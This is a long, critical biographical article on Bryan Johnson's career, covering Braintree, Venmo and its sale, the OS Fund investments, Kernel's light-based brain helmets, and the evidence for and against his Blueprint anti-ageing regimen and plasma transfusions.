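# Bryan Johnson: from Braintree and Venmo to Kernel, OS Fund and Blueprint

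## Braintree, Venmo and the sale to PayPal

Bryan Johnson (born 1977) is an American entrepreneur from Utah who made his money in online payments and has since spent much of it on science, brain technology and an attempt to slow his own ageing. In 2007 he founded Braintree, which helped websites take credit cards, and he sold it in 2013. He started OS Fund, which invests in young science companies, in 2014; Kernel, which builds devices that measure brain activity, in 2016; and Blueprint, a health regimen that became a business, in 2021. Blueprint grew into a movement with the slogan "Don't Die", and in June 2026 Johnson named his longevity company Immortals. Two terms from AI research are important in his later work: superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend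 them to pursue.

### Before Braintree

At 19, Johnson began two years as a Mormon missionary in Ecuador. By 21 he had a plan to start a successful business, become a billionaire by 30 and use the money to help others, according to Chicago Booth Magazine's *Braintree's Bryan Johnson is Looking Ahead to Frontiers Unknown*.

According to Royle (2023), in *How did Bryan Johnson make his money?*, Johnson sold mobile phones as a student at Brigham Young University and hired other students to sell service plans with them, at a commission of about $300 a sale. That business helped pay for his degree. He then started Inquist, an internet-telephony company similar to Skype, which closed in 2001. A property project with his brother also failed, and Johnson came out of these ventures heavily in debt.

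In 2003 he took a commission-only job selling card-processing services to shops, door to door. Shopkeepers did not want to see him. In a 2021 interview for the Polsky Center's *Where Are They Now?* (2021), a podcast from the University of Chicago's entrepreneurship centre, Johnson described his way in: he offered $100 for a few minutes of the owner's time, then explained how card processors made their statements confusing and overcharged people. He became the top seller among 400 nationwide, according to a March 2011 profile in Signal v. Noise, the blog of the software company 37signals. (37signals was a Braintree customer, so this was a friendly venue.)

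He was also studying for an executive MBA at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, which he finished in 2007. That year he entered Braintree in the school's start-up competition, the New Venture Challenge. Johnson has said that the professor Waverly Deutsch told him his first presentation was awful. Deutsch then coached the team, and Braintree won.

Johnson calculated that he needed $2,100 a month to quit his job and start Braintree, so he flew to Utah and asked his old customers to switch to him. Enough of them did to bring in $6,200 a month. When a reader of the Signal v. Noise profile objected to his taking a former employer's customers, Johnson replied that he had waited for his non-compete agreement to expire. These first clients were ordinary shops that needed no software, and their fees paid for the development of Braintree's main product, a payment gateway.

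### One card purchase, step by step

A payment gateway is software that lets an online merchant accept cards by passing the transaction securely to banks and card networks. When a customer buys a $50 jacket from a website, the payment goes through two stages, which PayPal's *How online payment processing works* calls authorization and settlement.

Authorization comes first, while the customer waits. The customer types in a card number, and the gateway encrypts it and sends it to a payment processor. The processor passes the request through the card network (Visa, for example) to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks for sufficient funds and signs of fraud, then approves or declines the request and sends its answer back along the same route. If the bank approves, it has promised payment, but the shop has not yet received the money.

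During settlement, the issuing bank pays the money through the card network into the shop's merchant account, and it then moves to the shop's ordinary bank account. According to PayPal's guide for Braintree users, a business has to apply for a merchant account because it works somewhat like a line of credit.

Every company that handles a card payment takes a cut. Braintree's standard charge in 2012 was 2.9% of the sale plus 30 cents, so the jacket would have cost the shop $1.75 in fees. Bill Ready, by then Braintree's chief executive, said in American Banker's *Braintree Buys Venmo to Make 'One-Click' Mobile Wallets* that the company's margin was a few basis points (hundredths of a percent) after it paid the card issuer. On a $50 sale, each basis point is half a cent. A company with margins this small needs to process an enormous volume of payments.

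### Why start-ups chose it

Financial History (2020) counts 10 to 15 separate exchanges and checks in a single online sale. Braintree bundled them and sold the gateway together with the merchant account, recurring billing and storage of card numbers. A young company could buy all of this from one supplier and work on its own product.

Braintree won its first large contract, with OpenTable, because it could store card details. The restaurant-booking site had to keep diners' card details with their reservations but did not want the security obligations of holding card numbers on its own servers. OpenTable's co-founder Chuck Templeton, who was advising Johnson, introduced him to the company. Johnson recalled in 2021 that OpenTable offered $1.4 million over three years and a $98,000 signing bonus, and that he used the money to hire three software engineers.

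Stored cards let Uber charge passengers automatically when they got out of the car. Johnson said that Braintree worked closely with Uber to build this. A commenter on tim.blog (2015), the site of the podcaster Tim Ferriss, claimed to be the Uber engineer who had picked Braintree over an older gateway, Authorize.net. The commenter wrote that no salesperson had ever called, and that Braintree's developers got in touch unprompted when they suspected a problem. Nobody has verified the comment, but it fits Johnson's 2011 claim that 99% of customers came by word of mouth.

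Braintree designed its gateway for the programmers who would have to install it. Seven developers wrote code libraries for six programming environments, so that a start-up could connect to the gateway in whatever language it already used. They also worked out how to do maintenance without taking the service down. In a post on how they built the software, Braintree engineers described holding incoming requests for a few seconds, making the change, and then letting the requests through. They also built the software to slow down any merchant that flooded the system, without affecting the others. Reliability was a selling point for a business like Airbnb, which takes bookings at all hours and loses sales when the gateway is down.

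Braintree attracted merchants despite its high minimum fee, which was at first $200 a month. Johnson put this at four to eight times what competitors asked, and Braintree later lowered it to $75. Johnson made it easier for merchants to leave their existing provider. Payment companies often refused to hand over the card numbers they had stored for a merchant, so switching meant asking every customer to enter their details again. Braintree campaigned for providers to release this data, and Johnson openly acknowledged that Braintree, as the newcomer, had the most to gain.

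### Growth and a new chief executive

The business magazine *Inc.* ranks private American companies by how much their revenue has grown, in percentage terms, over three years. Braintree came 47th in 2011. Its revenue had gone from $100,000 in 2007 to $4.6 million in 2010, according to the figures that Finovate, a financial-technology events company, took from the list. That is very fast growth, though the starting point flatters it: $100,000 was the minimum for entering the list at all. (It also sits awkwardly with Johnson's later recollection that revenue was heading past $1 million in "year one", unless he was counting from the OpenTable contract.)

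In 2012 Braintree fell to 415th on the Inc. 500 list, although its revenue had more than doubled in 2011, to $9.9 million, and its staff had reached 60, according to Finovate's *Braintree Acquires Venmo for $26 Million, Ranked 415 on Inc 500 List*. Growth was now measured from 2008, when the company was already larger, so similar progress produced a smaller percentage increase.

Braintree processed payments worth far more than its revenue. In June 2011, Braintree (2011) reported that it was processing payments at a rate of $3 billion a year. By July 2012 the annual rate was over $4 billion, from more than 2,000 merchants, according to the City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Joins Braintree to Announce Company Will Triple Staff*.

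Johnson had run Braintree for four years without outside investors before he accepted $34 million from the venture capital firm Accel Partners in June 2011. In a post for Braintree, he explained the decision mostly in terms of risk. A company that provides merchant accounts can have to cover the refunds if a merchant collapses and its customers demand their money back. Braintree's merchants were getting bigger, so it needed a stronger balance sheet.

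In October 2011 Johnson became chairman, and Bill Ready, an experienced payments executive, replaced him as chief executive. Johnson wrote on the Braintree blog that he had been looking for the right person for over a year and would stay "very active", working on long-term vision and strategy. He had told Signal v. Noise that spring, "I'm not particularly passionate about payments", adding that his passion was for building a good company.

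Ready's takeover affects how much of the outcome to credit to Johnson. Johnson saw the market opportunity, won the early customers and hired the first engineers. But Braintree's payment volume roughly quadrupled in the two years after Ready took over, and Financial History credits Ready with the decision to build for shopping on phones. Shopping on a phone was hard in 2011 because shoppers had to pinch and zoom around pages designed for desktop screens and then type in a 16-digit card number.

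### Venmo

Andrew Kortina and Iqram Magdon-Ismail founded Venmo in 2009, although summaries of Johnson's career sometimes give the impression that he did. Braintree bought Venmo three years later for $26.2 million. VentureBeat dates the deal to 14 June 2012, and Venmo (2012) announced it on 16 August.

Venmo was a phone app for paying friends, for example for a share of the rent or a restaurant bill. Unusually, users could see one another's payments and the attached messages, much as they would on a social network. Johnson has said that the founders "deserve all the credit" for this idea, which ran against the usual assumption that payments should be private. The company had 23 people in New York. It was handling about $10 million in payments a month and growing by 30% monthly, according to The Next Web's *Braintree snaps up friend-to-friend payments startup Venmo for $26.2 million* (2012).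 Braintree was then handling more than thirty times as much.

Ready said in 2012 that Braintree bought Venmo to offer one-click buying on phones. Thousands of apps and websites already used Braintree, and many of their customers had a card stored with one of them. With a Venmo wallet, those customers could pay at any of the other merchants with a single tap, without retyping the card number.

Johnson's answer, nine years later, was about bank fees. He said he had argued in his 2007 business plan that PayPal was the only company making real money in online payments. PayPal's users could pay from a bank account instead of a card, so PayPal could charge merchants around 3% and avoid paying most of it to card issuers. Other payment companies kept very little of what they charged. To do the same as PayPal, Braintree would need consumers as well as merchants, and it is hard to start a business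 that has to attract both at once. He planned to sign up the best merchants first and buy a consumer payments company four or five years later.

The two explanations are compatible, and the timing matches Johnson's account of the plan. But Johnson was recalling it long after the purchase had turned out well, while Ready was speaking at the time about what Braintree intended to build.

### The sale

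On 26 September 2013 eBay, the online marketplace company that owned PayPal, announced that it had agreed to buy Braintree, including Venmo, for about $800 million in cash. eBay put Braintree under PayPal, which many later accounts mistakenly name as the buyer. Braintree was to continue as a separate service, with Ready still in charge and reporting to PayPal's president, David Marcus. eBay's announcement quoted both men and did not mention Johnson. The deal closed that December.

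eBay expected Braintree to process about $12 billion in payments in 2013, around a third of it from mobile devices. It also told investors that the purchase would make no material difference to its revenue that year. Shawn Milne, an analyst at Janney Capital Markets, put Braintree's revenue at $100 million to $150 million a year, as reported by Ortutay (2013), in *EBay to buy payments company Braintree for $800M*. On that estimate eBay paid somewhere between five and eight times annual revenue. Milne saw two benefits for eBay: it gained people and technology, and it removed a growing competitor.

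Braintree's payment volume kept growing and reached nearly $23 billion in 2014, according to Fortune (2015). PayPal separated from eBay in 2015 and took Braintree and Venmo with it. Rao (2016) reported in *PayPal Is Okay If Millennials Don't Know It Owns Venmo* that Venmo handled $7.5 billion in 2015 and had its first $1 billion month in January 2016. That was a hundred times its monthly volume when Braintree bought it. PayPal had also begun to earn money from Venmo by letting merchants accept it for a small fee, much as Ready had described in 2012.

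Johnson wanted to leave. He recalled in 2021 that Braintree was clearly heading for a stock-market listing or a sale, and that either would normally have tied him to the company for another four years. He also said he could not see payments mattering on the timescale he cared about, which was centuries. TIME's *The Man Who Thinks He Can Live Forever* reports that he received more than $300 million, but does not break the figure down or specify whether it is before tax. He committed $200 million to OS Fund and Kernel.

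## OS Fund and Kernel: investments in science and brain technology

### OS Fund

Johnson announced OS Fund on 20 October 2014, ten months after the Braintree sale closed, with $100 million of his own money. "OS" stands for operating system, the software that a computer's other programs depend on. Johnson wrote in the fund's manifesto, quoted in Tech.co's *$100M Fund to Rewrite Operating System of Everyday Life*, that "everything in life has an operating system" and that the biggest leaps in progress happen at that level. DNA is the clearest example, because a company that can rewrite it reliably can then make medicines, fertilisers or materials. The fund's stated investment thesis is that biology is programmable.

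Johnson thought science was short of money just as it was becoming cheaper. The first human genome took 13 years and $2.7 billion to sequence, and by 2016 a laboratory could sequence one for less than $1,000. But federal support for research was falling, and venture capitalists considered science too slow, too expensive and too likely to fail completely, according to a profile in Chicago Booth Magazine.

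By the launch he had put $15 million into seven start-ups, including one that planned to mine asteroids. He told Fortune (2014) that a software investor might succeed with one company in ten, but that his own rate might be one in 100 or one in 1,000. OS Fund's first fund ended up with 28 companies, so at those odds it would probably have had no successes.

Johnson later described a much safer strategy. "We take market risk not scientific risk," he told Chicago Booth Magazine. Nearly all the companies had already shown that their core science worked, and nearly all had received government money. So OS Fund mostly paid to bring publicly funded discoveries to market and did little to replace the research grants whose decline had worried him.

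By August 2018, 27 of the 28 companies had raised more money, four were valued at over $1 billion and two had been acquired, according to Built In's *Deep tech* (2018). Johnson and his partner Jeff Klunzinger were then trying to raise $250 million for a second fund. These are good figures for a venture fund, but they mostly reflect what investors believed at the time. uBiome, one of the companies that Chicago Booth Magazine praised, analysed people's gut bacteria. The FBI searched its offices in 2019 while investigating its billing, and the company went bankrupt within months.

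Other companies in the portfolio lasted longer, though they did not always do what they had set out to do:

- **Vicarious** wanted to build a computer system that learns as the human brain does. It later turned to robots for warehouses and factories, and Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it in 2022.
- **Ginkgo Bioworks** engineers microbes for other companies, for example to make an ingredient that would otherwise come from a plant. It joined the stock market in 2021 at a valuation of about $15 billion. By June 2025 it was worth about $0.5 billion. OS Fund still gives Ginkgo as its main example of a successful investment, and may well have made money on it, depending on when it sold its shares.
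- **Matternet** built delivery drones for places with bad roads. In Bhutan, one of its drones took 14 minutes to make a trip that takes a car between one and four hours. Its best-known later work was in a richer country: in 2019 it began carrying medical samples for American hospitals with the delivery company UPS.

The $100 million for OS Fund was separate from the $100 million that Johnson promised to his next company, Kernel. Some accounts combine the two and credit OS Fund alone with $200 million.

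### Kernel's first plan: a memory prosthesis

Johnson founded Kernel in 2016 because he thought people would need to improve their intelligence as AI advanced. He hired neuroscientists to review brain research and find a scientist to work with, according to IBTimes UK's *Brain chips*. They chose Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, and Johnson phoned him unexpectedly. Berger became Kernel's chief science officer.

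Berger was developing a neuroprosthesis, a device connected to the brain that replaces or assists one of its functions. The most successful example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. More than 200,000 deaf people had one by 2013, according to *Memory Implants* (Cohen, 2013). Berger wanted to do something similar for the hippocampus, the part of the brain that turns short-term memories into long-term ones. He had already studied its neurons for most of 35 years.

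When a person learns something, a pattern of electrical signals enters the hippocampus, passes through several groups of neurons and comes out as a different pattern, which the brain can store. Disease or injury can interrupt this process partway. To work around the damage, Berger's method starts by using electrodes to record the signals entering and leaving one stage of the process while an animal or a patient memorises something. The researchers collect many of these pairs and fit a mathematical model that predicts the output from the input.

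The model then runs on a small processor. When new signals arrive, the processor calculates what a healthy hippocampus would have sent on, and a second set of electrodes stimulates the neurons beyond the gap to produce that pattern. Nobody has to know what the signals mean, and Berger told the Financial Times (2015) that it was like translating from Spanish to French "without being able to understand either language". However, the model has to learn from healthy output, and the patients who most need the device may have little left to record.

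By 2015 Berger's team had good results in rats and monkeys and had begun testing the method in people. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was funding the work in the hope of helping soldiers with memory loss. The implant helped monkeys remember more on difficult memory tests, according to Slashdot's *Startup Aims To Commercialize a Brain Implant To Improve Memory*. The volunteers were epilepsy patients in hospital, where surgeons often implant electrodes anyway to find the source of seizures. Berger said in 2016 that the first human results were good, but the equipment was not yet portable.

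This memory work was promising, but it was a long way from Johnson's goal of a device that makes healthy people more intelligent. In October 2016 he announced a "$100M commitment" to Kernel and said he wanted to build "the world's first neural prosthetic for human intelligence enhancement". The text survives as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Kernel's Quest to Enhance Human Intelligence*.

### The change of plan

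Four months later Kernel's priorities had changed. In February 2017 it agreed to buy the clinical development programme of Kendall Research Systems, a company that grew out of MIT. Kendall sold tools to neuroscientists, and its founder, Christian Wentz, had also been quietly developing implants that could carry much more data to and from the human brain. Adam Marblestone, who had worked out the physical limits on recording brain activity, became Kernel's chief strategy officer. The MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden, best known as a co-inventor of optogenetics, a way of controlling chosen brain cells with light, became senior scientific adviser. Kernel had already listed him on its advisory board the previous September.

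Johnson (2017), in *Kernel Acquires KRS to Build Next-Generation Neural Interfaces*, complained that neurology had advanced through "independent shots", each of which tested one clinical idea. He wanted to build better interfaces first, collect far more data from the brain, and use the data to work on many diseases. He did not mention Berger or the memory prosthesis, which no longer fitted because it was one device for one function. Johnson made the same case for a broad platform in Neurotech Reports' *Building Better Brains* (2017).

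In April 2017, before Kernel gave up on implants, proto.life's *It's On! The Race to Wire the Brain* still described the company's goal as a brain prosthetic to enhance intelligence. According to the article, implants had an old problem: scar tissue often builds up around the electrodes until they stop working. Surgery is another obstacle, because few healthy people would agree to it.

Kernel compared every available method of measuring the brain on usefulness, scalability, ease of use and technical readiness. In 2018 it began developing a light-based helmet, according to the history on Kernel's website. The company now calls its choice of devices worn outside the head an "early decision", although it came about two years after Johnson founded the company to build an implant. A helmet is safe enough for anyone to wear, but the choice was a large concession because Kernel's helmets could only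 read brain activity, while Berger's prosthesis was meant to write signals into the brain as well.

### Flux and Flow

In May 2020 Kernel presented two devices, Flux and Flow, and offered to run brain studies with them for companies and researchers.

Flux measured the combined magnetic field produced by the tiny electric currents in many active neurons. Its sensors contained an alkali-metal vapour, whose effect on a beam of light changes with the magnetic field around it. The magnetic signal appears almost at the same moment as the neural activity, so a device like this can follow the brain from one millisecond to the next. The equipment has to cancel or block the Earth's magnetic field, which is hundreds of millions of times stronger than the brain's.

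Flow measured blood in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where changes in blood supply give an indirect sign of which areas are active.

Kernel also announced Sound ID, a program that could identify which snippet of speech a person was hearing from a few seconds of brain data. Kernel reported 100% accuracy but did not state how many people or snippets it had tested. Recognising a known recording is also far easier than working out unknown words from brain activity.

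Flow became the company's first hardware product, and Flux does not appear among the products Kernel sells today.

That July Kernel raised $53 million, its first money from outside investors. The announcement put Johnson's own investment "to date" at $54 million. He had promised $100 million in 2016, and less than four years later he had paid in a little over half of it. Proto.life and Built In had both wrongly reported the full amount as already invested. Johnson also took part in the 2020 round, so his final total was slightly higher than $54 million. The following year, Newsio's *Kernel Helmet That Is Claimed to Read Human Mind Starts Shipping* put Kernel's total funding at about $110 million, half of it from him.

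### How Flow measures the brain with light

Flow uses light pulses to measure changes in blood oxygen in the outer brain, a technique called time-domain functional near-infrared spectroscopy (TD-fNIRS). The helmet weighs 2.2 kg and contains 52 modules, each with a laser source surrounded by six detectors, according to *Assessing changes in regional cerebral hemodynamics in adults*.

The laser sends a pulse of light lasting picoseconds (trillionths of a second) into the scalp. It uses two wavelengths, one red and one near-infrared, because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb them in different proportions. The photons, or particles of light, bounce around in the skin, skull and brain, and a small fraction come back out near a detector.

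The detector records when each photon arrives. Photons that arrive late have travelled further and are more likely to have reached the brain than early ones, which pass mostly through the scalp and skull. Light covers about two centimetres of tissue in 100 picoseconds, so the timing has to be extremely precise. A simpler fNIRS device measures only the brightness of the returning light, which combines the effects of blood in the scalp and blood in the brain. With arrival times, a computer can give more weight to the late photons. It then compares the two colours to calculate how much oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood the light passed through.

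Even a perfect measurement of blood would track thought slowly and indirectly. Active neurons use oxygen, and nearby blood vessels widen to supply more. The extra blood peaks about five seconds later, whereas a neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. Blood flow also changes with heart rate, breathing and many drugs. Flow can show that a region was busier during one task than another, but it cannot follow thoughts as they happen.

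TD-fNIRS existed long before Kernel, but in expensive, bulky laboratory machines. Kernel engineered it to fit into a helmet. *Kernel Flow* (Ban, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the lasers, detectors and electronics into small modules. A 2023 review, *Wearable, high-density fNIRS and diffuse optical tomography technologies*, called Flow the first wearable time-domain system on the market, but added that it had received little validation so far.

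Hair was a serious problem for the first version of Flow. That version has 2,206 channels, each pairing a light source with a detector. For *How much do time-domain functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) moments improve estimation*, researchers at Boston University recorded six people at rest for five minutes each. They could use 73.9% of the shortest channels, which mainly measure the scalp. Light has the best chance of passing through the brain in the 1,380 longest channels, but the researchers could use only 5.6% of those, or about 77 per person. Dark or thick hair and poor contact with the head all reduced the signal. The second version, Flow2, performs about as well as research-grade machines on standard tests, according to *A compact time-domain diffuse optical tomography system for cortical neuroimaging*.

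### What Kernel found with it

In 2023 Kernel published a study of ketamine, an anaesthetic that causes altered states of consciousness at lower doses, sponsored by Cybin, which develops psychedelic medicines. *Measuring acute effects of subanesthetic ketamine on cerebrovascular hemodynamics in humans* describes how fifteen healthy volunteers wore the Flow helmet during two sessions, with an injection of salt water in the first and ketamine in the second. Ketamine changed how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together, and Kernel reported that these changes correlated with how mystical the volunteers said the experience had been.

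The study showed that people can wear the helmet through an intense drug experience and that it can detect a difference between ketamine and saline. It is weaker evidence about what ketamine does to neurons. Everyone received saline first, so some of the difference could come from being more used to the procedure the second time. Ketamine also raises heart rate and blood pressure, which directly affect blood in the brain. Measuring heart rate with the same helmet helps, but it is hard to separate these circulatory effects completely from the effects on neurons.

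In a second study, volunteers drank a different amount of alcohol on each of three days, including none on one day, and did a computer task while wearing the helmet. Kernel found that brain activity changed with the dose, and did so before the volunteers' performance on the task got measurably worse. This result is more useful because it suggests that the helmet can detect something an ordinary test would miss.

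Kernel's most ambitious medical project is to predict which patients with depression will benefit from a treatment. In November 2024 Kernel (2024) reported interim results for 30 patients who had completed six weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic coil held against the head stimulates the brain. Seventeen improved substantially. Kernel could "predict" the outcome for 26 of the 30 patients (87%) from scans taken before the first session. Guessing that everyone would improve would have been right for 17. The gap is large, but 30 patients is a very small sample for this kind of work, and a formula that fits one small group often does much worse on the next. Tundra Space's *PREDICT-ACC* (2025) lists a further study of 100 people, which is due to finish on 15 December 2026.

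### Kernel after Johnson

In early 2023, Johnson handed the role of chief executive to Ryan Field, an engineer who had helped develop Flow. Field still runs the company and is also its chief technology officer. Under him, Kernel has focused on health. It released Flow2 in July 2023 and sold it to researchers for $99,200, about twice the $50,000 price of the original helmet.

In autumn 2025 Kernel launched its first two products for wellness clinics, and five clinics were offering scans at the time (Kernel, 2025). One product is a seven-minute scan that produces a "Brain Age" score. The other takes 30 minutes and combines results on mental tasks with data from Flow and from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

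In 2016 Johnson wanted to read the brain's signals and rewrite them. Kernel has built a good instrument for reading them, but it measures only blood in the outer brain and does not enhance anyone's intelligence. A clinic could use it to check whether sleep, exercise or a drug improves someone's score, but the instrument would not cause the improvement. Kernel's stated aim has changed accordingly, and is now to make brain health "measurable, actionable, and accessible".

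The medical products are still in development. In July 2025, Kernel published a study in which Flow picked up patterns of brain activity associated with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that sometimes leads to dementia. Kernel had expected full results from its first depression study by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 it still described the results on its website as early.

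## Blueprint: an experiment on ageing that became a business

On 13 October 2021, while he was still running the brain-measurement company Kernel, Johnson announced Project Blueprint. His target was a biological age of 18. According to the Daily Dot, he wanted to estimate the biological age of more than 70 organs and then lower each one as far as he could. Biological age compares a body or an organ with the average for people of different ages, so a 45-year-old might have the lungs of a typical 35-year-old.

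### How the regimen works

Johnson's medical team starts with biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the body's state, such as blood pressure or a chemical mark on DNA. By 2023 the team was tracking more than 100 health measurements, using blood tests, scans and wearable devices. When a result is worse than they would like, they search published research for a food, drug or treatment that might improve it. Johnson tries it, the team measures again, and they decide whether to keep it.

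Between measurements, Johnson follows the resulting rules whether or not he feels like it. He used to raid the fridge for snacks and felt he couldn't stop. "My mind was always a rascal," he said at a conference covered by Fortune (2023), so he decided to put his body in charge instead. In early 2024 he ate his last meal of the day at 11 a.m., went to bed by 8:30 p.m. and took more than 100 supplement pills a day, according to *Biohacking millionaire Bryan Johnson welcomes the ‘haters’ like Elon Musk* (Pringle, 2024).

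Mikhail (2023), in *A 45-year-old tech CEO is spending millions a year to be 18*, reported that Johnson was on course to spend over $2 million that year and that his doctor considered the results minimal. The reported cost was still about $2 million a year in October 2026. By then Johnson had a medical laboratory of sorts at home and used AI tools to look for patterns in 4.2 billion data points about his body.

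Johnson sometimes gives up a treatment after the second round of measurements. He took rapamycin because it extends the lives of mice. The drug suppresses the immune system and helps prevent the rejection of transplanted organs. He stopped after side effects that TechSpot's *Longevity-obsessed millionaire Bryan Johnson wonders whether his bid to live forever* lists as skin infections, high blood sugar, abnormal blood fats and a faster resting heart rate.

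He has given up many of his pills too. At one time he took 111 a day. He was down to between 50 and 60 around the start of 2025, and to 30 by March 2026. (Fewer pills need not mean proportionally fewer ingredients, since Blueprint also makes a powder that combines several.)

### The plasma transfusions

Johnson's best-known experiment was with plasma, the liquid part of blood. In the early 2000s researchers surgically joined old mice to young ones so that they shared a blood supply, and some of the old mice's tissues seemed to recover. The idea reached Silicon Valley, and by 2017 a start-up called Ambrosia was charging people $8,000 to join a trial of young blood.

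Irina Conboy, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on one of the mouse studies, did not think the studies justified giving young blood to people. In an interview quoted by Smithsonian magazine, she pointed out that joined mice share organs as well as blood. The old mouse uses the young mouse's liver and kidneys, which could explain its improvement even if young plasma has no special ingredient.

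Johnson had six plasma exchanges, one a month, each of one litre. In an exchange, the clinic removes some of the patient's plasma and replaces it with a donor's. His teenage son donated the plasma for one exchange, and other young donors supplied the rest. Johnson's team then checked his body fluids, scans and device readings. In July 2023 he announced that he was stopping the exchanges, with "no benefits detected" (Fortune, 2023).

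Johnson deserves credit for publishing a failure, but the experiment could not have shown much about whether the plasma worked. He had no comparison group and continued the rest of his regimen throughout. He also had little room for improvement if, as he says, his biomarkers were already close to those of an 18-year-old. He suggested that young plasma might still help people who were biologically older.

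Johnson gave his own plasma to his father, who was about 70, and wrote that November that his "super blood" had reduced his father's age by 25 years, according to Pringle (2024), in *Bryan Johnson, the tech founder spending millions to be 18 again*. That is a large claim to base on one patient. A plasma exchange also removes the recipient's old plasma, so even a real improvement would not show that Johnson's plasma had caused it.

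The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers about young plasma four years before Johnson's experiment. Infusions had "no proven clinical benefit" against ageing or memory loss, according to its *Important Information about Young Donor Plasma Infusions for Profit* (2019). The FDA repeated the warning after his experiment in its *Update to Important Information about Young Donor Plasma Infusions Offered for Profit* (2024), which lists infections, allergic reactions and breathing problems among the risks of plasma transfusion. Doctors accept those risks for patients who are bleeding heavily and cannot form clots, because plasma contains the clotting factors they lack, but a healthy person takes the same risks with no known benefit.

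### A pace of ageing of 0.503

In 2025 Johnson scored 0.503 on DunedinPACE, a blood test that estimates the pace of ageing from chemical marks on DNA. A score of 1.0 means one biological year per calendar year, so Johnson's score, taken literally, means that his body ages by about 184 days in a calendar year.

The test comes from a study of about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Belsky, Caspi and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging*. They calculated how quickly each person's health had declined from 19 measures, including blood pressure, kidney function and gum disease, taken at four ages between 26 and 45. They then looked for a pattern of chemical marks in blood taken at 45 that matched the rate of decline. A laboratory can now estimate that rate by looking for the pattern in a single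 blood sample.

The test works well for comparing groups. When Belsky and colleagues tried it on other groups, people with higher scores had more illness and disability and tended to die sooner. Repeat tests gave similar results, so Johnson's score is unlikely to be a simple laboratory error.

Johnson's score of 0.503 does not mean that he will live twice as long as other people, or even that he will reach 90. The developers fitted the test to physical decline before the age of 46, not to lifespan. Nobody has followed a large group of people with scores near 0.5 until they died. A low score may mean a lower risk of death, as not smoking does, but two people with the same score can still die decades apart. The test also does not look for particular diseases. When Johnson recorded his score, he very probably already had the stomach disease that his doctors diagnosed in 2026.

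The score also can't show how much Blueprint has achieved. Some people score low without an elaborate regimen because of their genes, upbringing or ordinary good habits. In *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023) analysed a randomised trial in which healthy adults tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. Their DunedinPACE scores fell by only 2 to 3% compared with those of people who ate normally, and two other DNA-based measures of ageing did not change significantly. Johnson's score is about 50% below average. I would be surprised if more than a modest part of that gap came from Blueprint.

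Johnson has also turned these measurements into a contest, and since 2023 he has competed on a public leaderboard for slow ageing. In July 2024 The Times of London reported that a competitor named Hardison was in fourth place, ahead of Johnson.

### One subject and many treatments

Suppose Johnson starts two new supplements, changes his bedtime by an hour, and finds a month later that his cholesterol has fallen. Any of the three changes could be responsible, or none of them. A clinical trial deals with this by giving one treatment to a randomly chosen half of a large group and comparing the two halves, but Johnson is experimenting on himself and has no comparison group. Dan Buettner, who popularised the study of places where people live unusually long, called him a "walking experiment".

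A doctor can test whether a pill lowers one person's blood pressure by alternating it with a dummy pill for several weeks at a time, in random order, without telling the patient which is which. This works only if the effect appears quickly and wears off when the patient stops taking the pill. The method doesn't suit ageing, because ageing is slow and nobody can repeat a lifetime without the pills.

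Ram Hariharan, who teaches data science at Northeastern University and studies anti-ageing research, sees another limit to this kind of tracking. Most of what people learn from it leads back to the same advice about sleep, exercise, diet, stress, smoking and alcohol, he said in Northeastern Global News' *What Bryan Johnson’s diagnosis says about the limits of health tracking*. This is a serious problem for Johnson's $2 million regimen, because his good sleep, daily exercise and mostly plant-based diet could account for much of his good health without the rest of the programme.

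Other researchers doubt the size of the results. Moshe Szyf, a professor of pharmacology at McGill University, is sceptical that science can yet do what Johnson claims to have done. Andrew Steele, a longevity scientist and author, has stressed that none of Johnson's practices can change his genes.

Johnson replies that people a million years ago could not have imagined that a small white pill would cure an infection. This is a fair argument that medicine may one day slow ageing, which he expects AI to bring about, but it is not evidence that his present regimen does. He also says that his own lifespan is beside the point, because he wants to persuade the whole species to care about not dying. He adds that he has published his protocol and data for free.

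His reply about clinical trials is much weaker. In an October 2026 interview with Axios, Johnson dismissed the suggestion that he should pay for trials that could benefit everyone, saying the findings would be "insignificant in the grand scheme of things" (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Bryan Johnson's Rx for immortality*). But trials could show him which of his remaining 30 pills are worth taking, and his customers could use the answer too.

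In the same interview, *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70* (Mills, 2026), Johnson said that "basically everything on social media" about longevity was snake oil. The interviewer pointed out that this included Johnson himself. "You're right," he answered. "I've done this for years. Most things don't work." His answer is a reasonable summary of the evidence, and it is unusual coming from a man whose company sells supplements. His advice for most people begins with sleep, a healthy diet and exercise.

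### From a free protocol to a company

Johnson says he never intended to sell food. Friends and family, and then their friends, asked for the products he was using, and he kept saying yes. He had also become frustrated with buying from more than 100 suppliers and finding ingredients he considered unhealthy, so he created his own brand, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Blueprint Nabs $60 Million in Angel Funding*. Kate Tolo was his co-founder.

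In 2024 the company launched a subscription to its basic foods and supplements for $333 a month, or just under $4,000 a year. That is about one five-hundredth of what Johnson spends on himself. The subscription did not include the testing that is supposed to show whether the products work.

The business damaged his reputation. People called him a grifter, and his olive oil, which sold for $35 to $50 a bottle, became a popular joke. Johnson complained that selling his protocol cheaply had made people trust him less. I think the distrust was reasonable, because once he had products to sell, every good test result was also an advertisement for them.

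In July 2025 Johnson wrote on X that Blueprint had become a "pain in my ass". He was dealing with suppliers who shipped faulty goods when he wanted to work on how humanity would survive superintelligence. He considered selling the company or closing it, but decided instead to "go all in", raise money and hire a chief executive (Pringle, 2025, *Bryan Johnson is hiring a CEO for his company, Blueprint*).

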